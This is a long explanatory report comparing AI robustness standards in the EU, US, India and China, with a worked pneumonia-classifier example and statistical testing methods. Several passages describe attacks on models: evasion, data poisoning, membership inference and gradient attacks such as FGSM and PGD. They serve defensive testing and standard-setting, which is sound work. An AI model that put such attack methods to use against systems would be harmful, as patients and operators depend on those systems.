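JTC 21 first planned to cover robustness within a single document on trustworthiness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from the German standards body DIN, dates that project to 20 March 2024. By May 2025 the committee had split the document, and DIN opened a record for prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Serbia's standards body, ISS, lists the same project in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), with a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026.

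The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the working group had dealt with the last objections on 28 and 30 January. The group was about to send its final version to the Commission, the last step before the enquiry.

The enquiry on accuracy and robustness did not follow. By July, the list from Portail Qualité gave three parts of the series, and none of them covered either subject. On 4 August 2026 two new projects began, DIN's Part 4 on accuracy and DIN's Part 5 on robustness. The part numbers have therefore changed their meaning within a year:

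| Part of 18229 | February 2026 | July 2026 | Since 4 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging | Logging |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | Transparency |
| 3 | None | Human oversight | Human oversight |
| 4 | None | None | Accuracy |
| 5 | None | None | Robustness |

StandICT.eu, a site that follows digital standards, lists Part 2 under its new title, "Transparency", in *AI trustworthiness framework*. One of the German records still has the old title above an abstract about transparency, and DIN offers a draft dated January 2027 under that old title. Anyone who orders the draft for its robustness requirements will probably receive a text on transparency. For comparison, DIN sells the logging draft from 90.50 euros.

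These records don't include a reason for the split. JTC 21 most likely wanted each part to match one legal requirement, since it broke up the old Part 1 in the same way and the Commission had criticised the structure and scope of the drafts a year earlier. The split also means that a dispute over robustness tests need no longer delay work on accuracy. Alternatively, the Commission may have found the combined text too vague, which would fit its earlier complaint about technical detail, but there is no direct evidence for this.

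The split does create a technical problem, because the choice of score for a robustness test fits most naturally in the accuracy standard, Part 4. If Part 4 lets the provider of the pneumonia classifier report accuracy alone, a Part 5 test using the same metric will miss the sharp drop in precision at the second hospital. The two parts will need close cross-references, and neither has a published draft.

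The earlier draft's requirements are also unknown outside the committee, because JTC 21 keeps its working texts confidential. The draft's published scope included "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning requirements for every sector, and a method for adapting them to particular domains. It mentioned no metric, test or pass mark. Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the planned standards did not yet offer the range of options the Commission had asked for.

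The logging draft, which went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, is the best public clue to the style of the series. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces the draft's opening pages. Some requirements apply directly to the system, such as the ability to record events automatically. Others depend on risk. The provider first decides how much traceability suits the system's purpose, then answers set questions about each hazardous situation. If the harm could be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace it to its source. A robustness standard on the same pattern might require tests on every type of scanner whenever a missed diagnosis could do irreversible harm. Providers would still choose from a menu of options, but under rules that an auditor could check.

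The logging draft also takes its definition of performance from the AI Act, which defines it as the ability of a system "to achieve its intended purpose". If Part 5 does the same, a robust system will be one that keeps achieving its intended purpose when conditions change. The provider writes that purpose, so it could still try to exclude the bedside images. But the legal definition of intended purpose covers sales material as well as instructions for use. A provider that advertises its classifier for every hospital ward would find it much harder to argue that the intended purpose excludes images from portable machines.

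### Quality management and cybersecurity moved faster

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management, which the Commission cited in the Official Journal in October 2026. When its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, the draft had drawn 1,288 comments and fallen short of both the required number of national members and the required share of population. ETUC reported that the committee had set aside five days in London in March to work through the disputed comments. By July, Portail Qualité listed the standard as published.

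The Commission considered using the existing standard ISO/IEC 42001 but rejected it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited fundamental differences in the meaning of "risk" and in the purpose of the two management systems. ISO management standards treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act treats it as harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A misdiagnosis that costs the provider nothing may barely count as a risk under the ISO definition. CEN and CENELEC have still been adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but according to ETUC they don't intend it to give a presumption of conformity.

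EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers the provider's quality management system, but not with Article 15. As with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the provider still has to show separately how the classifier performs.

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers the other half of what researchers call robustness. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, its scope includes poisoned training data and pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. It covers organisational and technical measures and is meant to provide "objective criteria" to support decisions about them, so it appears to go further than a pure process standard. SIST, the Slovenian standards body, published its edition of the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), on 1 July 2026.

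Europe may therefore have a standard for attacks on AI systems well before it has one for ordinary changes in their surroundings. Hospitals need the second standard first. Although somebody might one day alter an X-ray to support an insurance claim, hospitals already face ordinary changes every night, such as the use of portable X-ray machines.

### The new deadlines and what providers can rely on meanwhile

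The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin in August 2026, when almost none of the standards existed. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, postponed the duties. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, they now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the existing safety laws listed in Annex I, they begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A pneumonia classifier would normally count as a medical device and fall into the second group.

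EN 18286 was cited about a year after its enquiry began in autumn 2025. At the same pace, Part 5 would have to enter enquiry around the end of 2026 to be in place for the first deadline, or by the summer of 2027 for the second. It looks unlikely to meet the first deadline, because the project opened in August and has no draft on record. It could meet the second if the working group can reuse the text it finished in January.

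Until then, a provider has to choose its own tests to show that its system is robust, and record the results in the technical documentation that the Act requires. It can borrow methods from ISO/IEC's 24029 series. None of this creates a presumption of conformity, and an authority may disagree with the provider's choices. For some biometric systems, the lack of a harmonised standard also means that the Act requires an outside body to carry out the conformity assessment, which the provider could otherwise do itself.

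National guidance can help a little. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, publishes a non-binding guide to robustness for use until the harmonised standards arrive. The guide lists prEN 18229-2, under its old title, as a key technical reference, so the parts to consult are now Parts 4 and 5.

As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This position does not cover the case in which the robustness standard is still unfinished when the duty begins.

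### Disputes over speed and secrecy

By autumn 2025 the Commission was pressing for standards that CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue". In October the two organisations adopted exceptional measures intended to deliver the main AI standards by the end of 2026. The most important measure, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, allows them to publish a standard after a positive enquiry without holding the formal vote.

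CEN and CENELEC have since decided to extend direct publication to all European standards. According to their *Improving the EN Development Process*, it becomes the default in the first quarter of 2027. A formal vote, shortened to four weeks, will take place only if the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry. In October 2026, the Commission made its own proposal to shorten standard-setting.

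The first AI standard, EN 18286, seems to have benefited little from the shortcut. It failed its enquiry, and the logging draft of May 2026 refers to it as "FprEN 18286", the prefix for a final draft awaiting a formal vote. Controversial standards will often follow this slower path, because a committee that takes a thousand comments seriously will usually make a technical change. The new default also gives a committee in a hurry a reason to leave a known flaw for the next revision, since fixing it would trigger another vote.

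The delay to the robustness text arose in drafting and in settling the structure of the series, so faster voting would not have prevented it either. More than two years passed between the first trustworthiness project and the opening of Part 5, and the subject never reached a public vote in that time.

The dispute over secrecy began in July 2025, when the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman. The group argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that large technology companies dominate their drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients.

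The Commission answered that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and that it does not hold a list of affiliations. It accepted that the public has a right to see cited standards, following a Court of Justice ruling of March 2024, but said this right does not cover drafts and minutes because releasing them would harm the organisations' commercial interests. As evidence that interests were balanced, it cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is limited because the survey drew 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and ETUC, which reports these figures, warns that the responses may not be representative. "Independents" may also include some of the consultants whose clients the campaigners wanted to know about, and a count of members does not show who writes the text.

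In a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration and accepting that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made a series of non-binding suggestions, which her office announced two days later (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

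A working group finished a draft of the robustness text in January 2026, but by August the committee had replaced the project with two new ones. Providers who had been preparing for prEN 18229-2 need to know whether Part 5 will keep its requirements. The answer might be in JTC 21's minutes, but the current rules don't allow providers to read them.

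## Standards and guidance in the United States, India and China

Outside the European Union, the provider of the pneumonia classifier will find mostly voluntary documents on robustness. American guidance lets each organisation choose the metric, the changes to test and the acceptable drop in performance. India's telecom engineers planned a robustness rating, and China's newest risk standard deals mainly with capabilities and procedures. Chinese requirements for chatbots and similar services set the clearest pass marks, but for harmful content rather than robustness.

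### Why NIST now writes "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the instruction covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes keep the old term, and nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

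For now the change affects only the name. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that SI keeps federal law's existing definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The pneumonia classifier fits that definition, so a new NIST document would call it super intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that elsewhere the word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A hospital manager could easily mistake NIST's "SI" guidance for advice about future technology and set it aside. SI is also the abbreviation for the International System of Units, on which NIST has published guides for decades.

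NIST adopted the new term quickly but unevenly. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which is much older than its present title, had the new heading by 30 September but still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". In December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues released the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) under the short name "Cyber AI Profile". NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, now uses the new name on its page *Cyber SI Profile*, even for working sessions held in spring 2026, months before the order. A search for NIST's work on a subject therefore needs to cover both names. Other agencies have been slower, and Giella reported on 6 December that some still wrote "AI".

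The substance could change later, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence (SI) and possible changes to existing statutes. The Wiley alert predicts that the review will cover the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards, and warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards and state laws. A buyer who cites both NIST and ISO/IEC can avoid most of this problem by adding one sentence to the contract that defines SI as AI within the meaning of section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code.

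### Robustness in NIST's risk framework

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides its advice into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's setting and its risks, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the results. Each function is a list of outcomes for an organisation to reach. Several outcomes under Measure bear on the pneumonia classifier:

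- The provider chooses metrics for the most significant risks first, and documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure.
- It demonstrates performance under conditions similar to those in which customers will use the system.
- It shows that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development.
- It evaluates safety with metrics that reflect reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring and the time taken to respond to failures.
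- It evaluates and documents security and resilience.
- It monitors how the system behaves once it is in use.

In this list, robustness appears by name under safety but has no outcome of its own, and resilience shares an item with security. None of the outcomes specifies m, T or e, so the provider has to choose all three and write them down.

The effect of NIST's framework depends on which of its outcomes a provider takes seriously. A provider that tests only on fixed scanners, and records that it has no results for portable machines, has documented a limit on generalisation, as the framework recommends. But if it sells to hospitals that take X-rays at the bedside, it has not demonstrated performance under conditions similar to those of use. A careful reader of the framework would notice this, but nobody is required to check, because NIST does not audit or certify organisations against the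 framework. Version 1.0 does recommend using independent assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system, and either might ask about the portable machines.

The second hospital can still use the framework as a source of questions. It can ask which risks the provider decided not to measure and why, and which hospitals the "similar conditions" came from. A contract could turn the answers into obligations by naming a set of scanners and setting a maximum loss of sensitivity, but whoever drafts it would have to supply the numbers.

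The draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, keeps the same four functions, and NIST is asking for public comments on it. Commenters who want it to treat robustness more precisely could ask that organisations be required to report, in one place, the metric they used, the changes they tested, the largest drop they found and the largest drop they would accept. This would help even without a pass mark. Two providers could still choose different limits, but a hospital would see how they differed.

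### NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks

NIST's other new draft is more specific but covers only deliberate attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102), Hamin and colleagues (2026) define terms for attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The group comes from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute, and includes Apostol Vassilev, whose proof about guardrails NIST announced in June. NIST published the draft on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft continues the older NIST AI 100-2 series under a new number and with changed wording.

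The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine-learning method, the stage of the life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Attacks on the pneumonia classifier show why a tester needs to consider several of these criteria together. The insurance fraudster with an altered X-ray carries out an evasion attack while the system is in use, and may control only one image. Someone who adds mislabelled images to the training archive carries out a poisoning attack, which happens before the product exists and can affect every later patient. A third person might query the classifier to find out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data, which breaches privacy without causing a wrong diagnosis.

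The attacker's knowledge and capabilities largely determine how hard the test is. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small change to an image will do the most damage, while one who sees only the final answers has to search by trial and error. A provider that tests against the weaker attacker will usually report a better result than one that tests against the stronger, yet both can truthfully write that they "tested resistance to evasion attacks". A standard that cites the taxonomy can remove this ambiguity by stating what the test attacker knows, what the attacker can alter and how many attempts the attacker gets.

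According to NIST's bulletin on the draft (2026), the new edition focuses on AI agents and adds an index of attacks on them alongside the general index. Other documents can cite individual entries in either index. This may be the draft's most practical feature for standards writers, since a committee could require tests against particular indexed attacks without debating definitions. NIST says the taxonomy is meant to inform other standards and future practice guides.

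A taxonomy is not binding and sets no result that a system must reach. It helps define T, the set of changes, for deliberate attacks, but does not specify m or e. The United States therefore has a detailed vocabulary for deliberate attacks and a much looser one for ordinary changes. Similarly, Europe's cybersecurity draft is ahead of its robustness draft.

### India's fairness rating and its plan for robustness

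In India the work falls to the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical body of the Department of Telecommunications. TEC began with fairness. Its standard TEC 57050:2023, on assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, is voluntary, and a developer can use it for self-certification or go to an independent assessor. The procedure has three steps:

1. The assessor examines the risk of bias, including which groups of people the system might treat worse.
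2. The assessor selects fairness metrics and determines a threshold for each.
3. The assessor tests the system in different scenarios and compares the results with the thresholds.

In a hypothetical test of the pneumonia classifier, testers might identify sex as a risk in the first step, then choose sensitivity as the metric and allow a gap of five percentage points in the second. If the classifier catches 90 of 100 ill men and 81 of 100 ill women, the nine-point gap exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of ten points, the same classifier would be within the limit. The result depends on the choices made in the second step as much as on the software, and a buyer who sees only a final rating can't tell how demanding the threshold was.

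The same steps would suit robustness well. If fixed and portable scanners take the place of men and women, the calculation is the inequality from the first section. The assessor chooses T in step one, chooses m and e in step two, and runs the test in step three. The first step is the hard part. A fairness assessor can start with a list of groups drawn from law and custom, such as sex, religion and caste. Nobody has an equivalent list of everything that might change around an X-ray machine, so a robustness rating would depend more on which changes the assessor thinks of.

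TEC planned a robustness standard on this model. In May 2024 Niraj Verma, a senior official of the telecommunications department, said in Geneva that TEC was developing one, according to bharatnet.in's *DoT Says, India Leading the Way in Drafting Global Standards*. Six months later Suraksha P (2024), in *MeitY, DoT at work on projects for fair AI development*, still described it as a proposal for voluntary standards to assess and rate the robustness of AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure. These announcements show what TEC intended in 2024 but include no standard number or set of metrics, so anyone drafting a tender should check TEC's current catalogue before referring to an Indian robustness rating.

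Recovery time was the only metric to emerge from the planning. Sumability's *Government Drafting Norms to Evaluate AI Systems' Reliability and Recovery Time*, a short summary of a news story, describes norms under which firms might certify themselves and publish ratings such as the time they take to restore a system after an outage. The sectors it lists include connected cars, drones, satellite internet and healthcare. TEC was to write an initial report on likely applications, robustness metrics and the government's role, and then consult industry.

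Recovery time measures resilience in the narrow sense defined by ISO/IEC 22989. Telecom engineers have long experience with it, and it is easy to check from a log. The competitor's classifier that took four days to return after a storage failure would rightly get a poor rating. But a rating would also need to count failures, because ranking systems by recovery time alone can be misleading. A system that fails every week for 10 minutes has a much shorter average recovery time than one that fails once a year for six hours, yet it is down for almost nine hours a year.

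Recovery time also does not capture failures in which the system keeps running. The original classifier missed pneumonias at the second hospital without crashing, so there was no outage to time. For an attack, recovery time also depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when staff notice the intrusion, a firm with poor monitoring can run a compromised system for a month, fix it within an hour of noticing and report a recovery time of one hour. A useful standard would start the clock at the first faulty output that anyone can later identify, and would measure accuracy under changed conditions separately.

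### China's risk-management standard

In the prefix of a Chinese standard, GB marks a national standard, YD marks a communications industry standard, and /T means the standard is "recommended", so compliance is voluntary.

YD/T 7173-2026 sets requirements for managing the risks of AI systems. 宋 (Song, 2026) reports in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, an article for the business outlet Yicai, that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote the standard with 22 universities, research institutes and technology companies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approved it in July 2026, and it took effect on 1 November. It applies to organisations that develop or use AI.

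The standard mainly sets out a procedure in which an organisation works through a checklist of risks. Each category of risk has several possible sources and matching controls. For example, the sources listed under the safety of application services include failing to tell people what a model can and cannot do. The organisation then analyses each risk and grades it as severe, high, medium or low. It treats unacceptable risks as "hidden dangers", a term also used in Chinese workplace safety, and sorts them into three further grades. The standard also provides for written reports on the assessment and the response.

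The grades are less quantitative than they look. In Song's examples, a small financial loss or some damage to an organisation's reputation is a low risk, and a halt to its key business or a leak of critical data is a severe one. An assessor has to decide what "small" means. The examples concern losses to organisations, whereas the second hospital cares mainly about harm to patients. They are only examples, but the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the AI Act partly because of this difference in what counts as a risk.

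Systems must also be able to control risk in eight respects: reliability, controllability, security, fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy and accountability. As Song describes it, the reliability requirement calls for value-alignment mechanisms, which steer a model's behaviour towards human purposes and norms. These mechanisms are meant to reduce harmful or inappropriate output and keep results in line with expected goals and ethical rules. A chatbot with an excellent alignment mechanism could still give wrong and inconsistent answers, which would make it unreliable as ISO/IEC and NIST use the word.

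The requirement fits the pneumonia classifier poorly. The wording on offensive output does not apply to a system that produces diagnoses. An auditor could perhaps use the wording on expected goals, since no hospital expects to miss a third of the pneumonias on its wards, but would have to supply the test and the limit. The accountability requirement looks more promising because it calls for a model audit with independent verification of how the system runs and what results it produces. The audit would find the problem if the independent auditor tested the classifier on bedside images.

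Song mentions no pass mark for any of the eight capabilities. The academy plans trials of the standard in finance and healthcare, and the healthcare trial would be a good place to decide which scanners to test and how large a drop in performance to allow.

### The Chinese pass marks and what they measure

Other Chinese documents do contain counts and pass rates. GB/T 45654-2025, which has applied since 1 November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services such as chatbots. It is the national-standard version of an earlier technical document, TC260-003 of February 2024. It is formally voluntary, but providers of public-facing services have a strong reason to follow it because Chinese regulators expect a security assessment before such a service opens.

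The 2024 document shows how the tests work. A provider assembles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering 31 kinds of risk, and further banks of questions that the service should refuse and questions that it should answer. It can carry out the assessment itself or commission someone else. The main limits in that document are these:

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
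| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | at least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

A provider preparing an assessment now should use the limits in the national standard, because a committee can change figures when it converts a document into a standard.

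The last two rows work well together. A service that refused every question would easily pass the first of these tests but fail the second, under which it may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 harmless questions. Vassilev's theorem about guardrails lacked this condition. The limit for the answers themselves is looser, since a service can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass.

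Nearly all of this concerns content safety. Most of the 31 risks involve forbidden political content, discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and violations of people's rights. The category closest to reliability covers inaccurate or unhelpful content in demanding uses such as medical information and automatic control. Even for that category, the assessor scores answers to a set of questions and does not have to measure how the score changes under different conditions.

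An assessor could turn the test into one for robustness by asking the same 1,000 questions again with spelling mistakes, in dialect or in wording designed to get past the filters, but the 90% pass mark alone would not measure robustness. Suppose a service gives acceptable answers to 99% of the plain questions and 91% of the altered ones. It passes both times, although its share of unacceptable answers has risen from 1% to 9%. A competitor that falls from 91% to 89% fails, although its performance has barely changed. A buyer will often want both an absolute limit, to check that the service is good enough under the altered conditions, and a limit on the drop, to check that it is robust.

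The Chinese rules set fixed percentages, but each provider builds its own question bank, so two services that both score 93% may have faced questions of quite different difficulty. In that respect, the rules are closer to a process standard than they appear.

The three parts of the GB/T 45288 series on large models cover general requirements, evaluation metrics and methods, and the maturity of a provider's service. The second part sets out metrics for a model's capabilities, and the third is used to grade the provider. Neither a capability score nor a maturity grade measures robustness by itself.

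China has pass marks for content but apparently not for the robustness of AI systems in general, partly because its regulators care a great deal about what chatbots write. Content may also be easier to test, since an official can list forbidden topics in advance and a person can read an answer and judge it. The conditions that might make a system fail vary by product, and a list written for chatbots would be useless for systems that read X-rays.

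### The documents compared

All the documents below are voluntary in themselves.

| Document | Written by | Robustness, resilience or reliability | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (US) | NIST | robustness within safety metrics; resilience with security | none; the organisation sets its own |
| SP 2400-102, draft (US) | NIST with outside researchers | terms for deliberate attacks and defences | none |
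| TEC 57050:2023 (India) | TEC | none; it rates fairness | thresholds set during the assessment |
| Robustness rating, as planned in 2024 (India) | TEC | robustness in telecom and digital infrastructure; recovery time | none announced |
| YD/T 7173-2026 (China) | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and 22 partners | reliability as value alignment; graded risks | none reported |
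| GB/T 45654-2025 (China) | national cybersecurity standards committee | mainly content safety | sample sizes and pass rates |
| GB/T 45288 series (China) | national standards committee | model capability and service maturity | metrics and grades, which do not measure robustness by themselves |

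## Measuring robustness with statistical tests and setting a pass mark

A robustness test compares a system's score under normal conditions with its score after something has changed, and a pass mark determines whether the result is acceptable. ISO (2021) describes a general workflow for such tests in TR 24029-1, its technical report on neural networks. ISO (2025) adds requirements for statistical tests in the draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, but neither document contains a pass mark.

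ISO registered the draft for voting on 2 December 2025, and its project record gives 28 April 2026 as the closing date. The ISO catalogue still listed the draft at that stage in June. According to ISO (2026), a draft needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and a final draft must then pass a second vote at the same threshold. Clause numbers and wording may therefore still change.

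Tamponi and colleagues call TR 24029-1 highly generic and doubt that one more part can add enough detail for every use. They also object that the series covers only neural networks. This doesn't affect the pneumonia classifier, but a provider whose product uses decision trees would have to apply the methods by analogy.

### Three families of method

TR 24029-1 sorts the methods into three families. Statistical methods run the system on a dataset and compute a score, which another laboratory can reproduce from the same data. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range. Empirical methods rely on field trials, observation and expert judgement.

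For the pneumonia classifier, a statistical test might count the errors on 1,000 blurred X-rays. A formal proof might show that no small change in brightness can alter the diagnosis of a particular image. In an empirical test, radiologists might use the classifier on a ward for a month and judge whether it behaved acceptably. Another group might judge it differently, so ISO advises testers to combine empirical methods with statistical ones.

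None of these methods measures robustness as a whole. A good result on blurred images supports a claim about the kind and strength of blur tested, but provides very little evidence of how the system performs on images from portable machines.

### From a goal to a set of test images

The workflow in TR 24029-1 has six steps: state the goal, plan the test, run it, analyse the outcome, interpret the results and decide. Most of the difficulty is in the first two steps.

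The report gives robustness to inputs unlike the training data as an example of a goal that is too vague. Its improved version adds that the inputs come from the same domain and may be hypothetical, and it refers to a list of metrics. It still doesn't specify the size of the change in inputs or the acceptable loss in performance. A testable goal for the classifier would be that its accuracy on chest X-rays of adults falls by no more than five percentage points when a portable machine replaces a fixed one.

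The tester then chooses a metric. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how a popular metric can miss a failure. They studied software that finds cars in laser scans and rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. When they applied a clear-weather threshold in rain, the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose above a limit they had fixed in advance. AUROC, the ranking measure that both medical studies in Tamponi and colleagues' comparison used, did not fall. The software still ranked good detections above bad ones, but the threshold now accepted too many bad ones. A hospital that uses a classifier with a fixed alarm threshold should therefore ask for sensitivity and false alarms at that threshold as well as AUROC.

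The next step is to specify the perturbations. The draft requires the organisation to do this at the inception stage, before development starts, and says that it should describe and justify their type, variability and intensity. The organisation can work top-down, by breaking the domain into conditions such as scanner type, exposure and patient position, or bottom-up, by collecting failures from real use and grouping them. The top-down approach misses conditions that nobody thought of, and the bottom-up approach works only after failures have happened.

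The strength of a perturbation can decide the result, because almost any classifier will withstand a blur too faint to see and none will withstand one that wipes out the lungs. One defensible approach is to measure the blur in a few hundred real bedside images and test up to the level that only the worst 5% exceed. For deliberate attacks, the draft fixes the largest change that the attacker may make. Two common methods on its list for computing the attack are the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which changes every pixel once in the direction that most increases the error, and Projected Gradient Descent, which takes many smaller steps and stays within the limit. The second usually finds more failures, so a result means little without the name of the attack and its settings.

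Finally, the tester needs data. The draft describes three types of dataset:

- An ordinary collection represents the intended domain, and software applies the perturbations to it.
- A collection of pairs contains a normal and an abnormal version of each item, which should differ only in the condition under test.
- A pair of collections has one set of normal items and one of abnormal items, possibly from different sources and of different sizes.

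Paired X-rays isolate the cause of a drop in score, but few patients have two X-rays taken minutes apart on different machines. Separate collections from each machine are easier to obtain. However, if the bedside patients are also older and sicker, the drop reflects differences in both the machines and the patients.

The tester should also record the exact version of the model. Engineers often round a network's internal numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and this can change its answers. The draft recommends checking the effect of such changes at deployment. It also requires the organisation to collect new data regularly during use and retest the model against the same thresholds.

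### Measuring the drop

Write A₀ for the score on undisturbed data and A₁ to A_k for the scores under k perturbations. The usual measures are:

- absolute drop under perturbation i = A₀ − A_i
- relative drop under perturbation i = (A₀ − A_i) / A₀
- average performance = (A₁ + … + A_k) / k
- worst-case performance = the smallest of A₁, …, A_k
- attack success rate = F / C

In the last line, C is the number of inputs the system classified correctly before the attack, and F is the number of those inputs it misclassified after the attack.

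Suppose a provider tests an improved version of the pneumonia classifier on 1,000 X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. The classifier labels 95% correctly. The provider then applies five perturbations to the same images. The last perturbation imitates images from a portable X-ray machine.

| Perturbation | Accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 88% | 7 points | 7.4% |
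| Image noise | 91% | 4 points | 4.2% |
| Tilted patient | 90% | 5 points | 5.3% |
| Short exposure | 86% | 9 points | 9.5% |
| Portable machine | 62% | 33 points | 34.7% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 83.4% and its worst-case accuracy is 62%. With a pass mark of 80%, it passes if the rule uses the average and fails by 18 points if the rule uses the worst case. It also fails a rule that allows accuracy to drop by at most ten points on average, because its average drop is 11.6 points.

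The simple average also gives all five conditions equal weight. A hospital could instead weight each score by how often the condition occurs. If 2% of its images come from portable machines and the other four conditions share the rest equally, the weighted average is about 88%. If half come from portable machines, it is about 75%. The classifier drops below the 80% mark once portable images make up about a third of the total. Weighting by frequency makes sense when errors matter about equally wherever they occur. A worst-case rule gives better protection when one condition affects an identifiable group, such as patients too ill to leave their beds.

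If an attacker turns 285 of the 950 correct answers into errors, the attack success rate is 30%. The draft instead uses the misclassification rate under attack, which is 33.5% here if the 50 images that were already wrong stay wrong. The gap between the two measures is larger for weaker systems. A classifier that starts at 60% accuracy and suffers the same 30% attack success rate ends with a misclassification rate of 58%, mostly from errors it made without any attack.

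Every one of these scores is an estimate from a sample. For a score A on n independent images, an approximate 95% interval is

A ± 1.96 √(A(1 − A)/n).

For the blurred images, this gives 88% ± 2.0 points, or roughly 86% to 90%. Halving the margin would require 4,000 images. A pass mark of 87% would lie inside the interval, so this test could not establish whether the classifier meets it. Patel and Jung allow for such cases with three verdicts. The data may show that a system meets the limit under the new condition, show that it does not, or leave the matter undetermined.

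The ISO draft has a cruder rule for performance drops. A system must count as robust if the measured drop is below the threshold, with no margin for sampling error. If the limit is 7.5 points, the measured drop of 7 points under blur passes. But if the blur made 70 answers wrong and corrected none, the confidence interval runs from about 5.4 to 8.6 points. TR 24029-1 at least calls for an appropriate statistical test before the decision. A committee could fix this by requiring the upper end of the interval to be below the limit, which would also give providers a reason to test on more images.

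### Who sets the pass mark, and on what grounds

The draft requires the organisation assessing the system to set the threshold before the assessment and document its reasons. The organisation must base the threshold on the task, domain, use, context, existing knowledge and good practice. TR 24029-1 adds that the people affected by the decision may need to approve the criteria. The factors listed in the draft are sensible, but they could equally well justify a limit of two points or ten.

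The draft also lets an organisation wait until the development stage to set the threshold, using a baseline performance evaluation. This is practical, since a limit that no existing system can meet is useless. It also lets a developer measure its own product and then choose a limit that the product narrowly meets.

Car makers have a more disciplined procedure. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions work as designed but not well enough, starts from acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. According to Patel and Jung, engineers can use those criteria to derive performance targets for individual parts, such as a maximum rate of false detections for a sensor.

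The second hospital could reason in the same way. Suppose it takes bedside X-rays of 200 pneumonia patients a year, and its doctors catch half of the classifier's misses from other signs. If the hospital will accept at most two extra delayed diagnoses a year, it can tolerate four extra misses among the 200 patients, so sensitivity may fall by two percentage points. The hospital can measure the number of patients and the share of misses its doctors catch, but the limit of two delayed diagnoses is a judgement about harm, which readers of the standard can now see and dispute.

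A pass mark can also be based on the performance of whatever the system replaces. A hospital might require the classifier to do at least as well on bedside images as the junior doctors who read them at night. This gives the pass mark a real-world basis, although the doctors' score is itself an estimate and may be poor.

### How many trials a reliability claim needs

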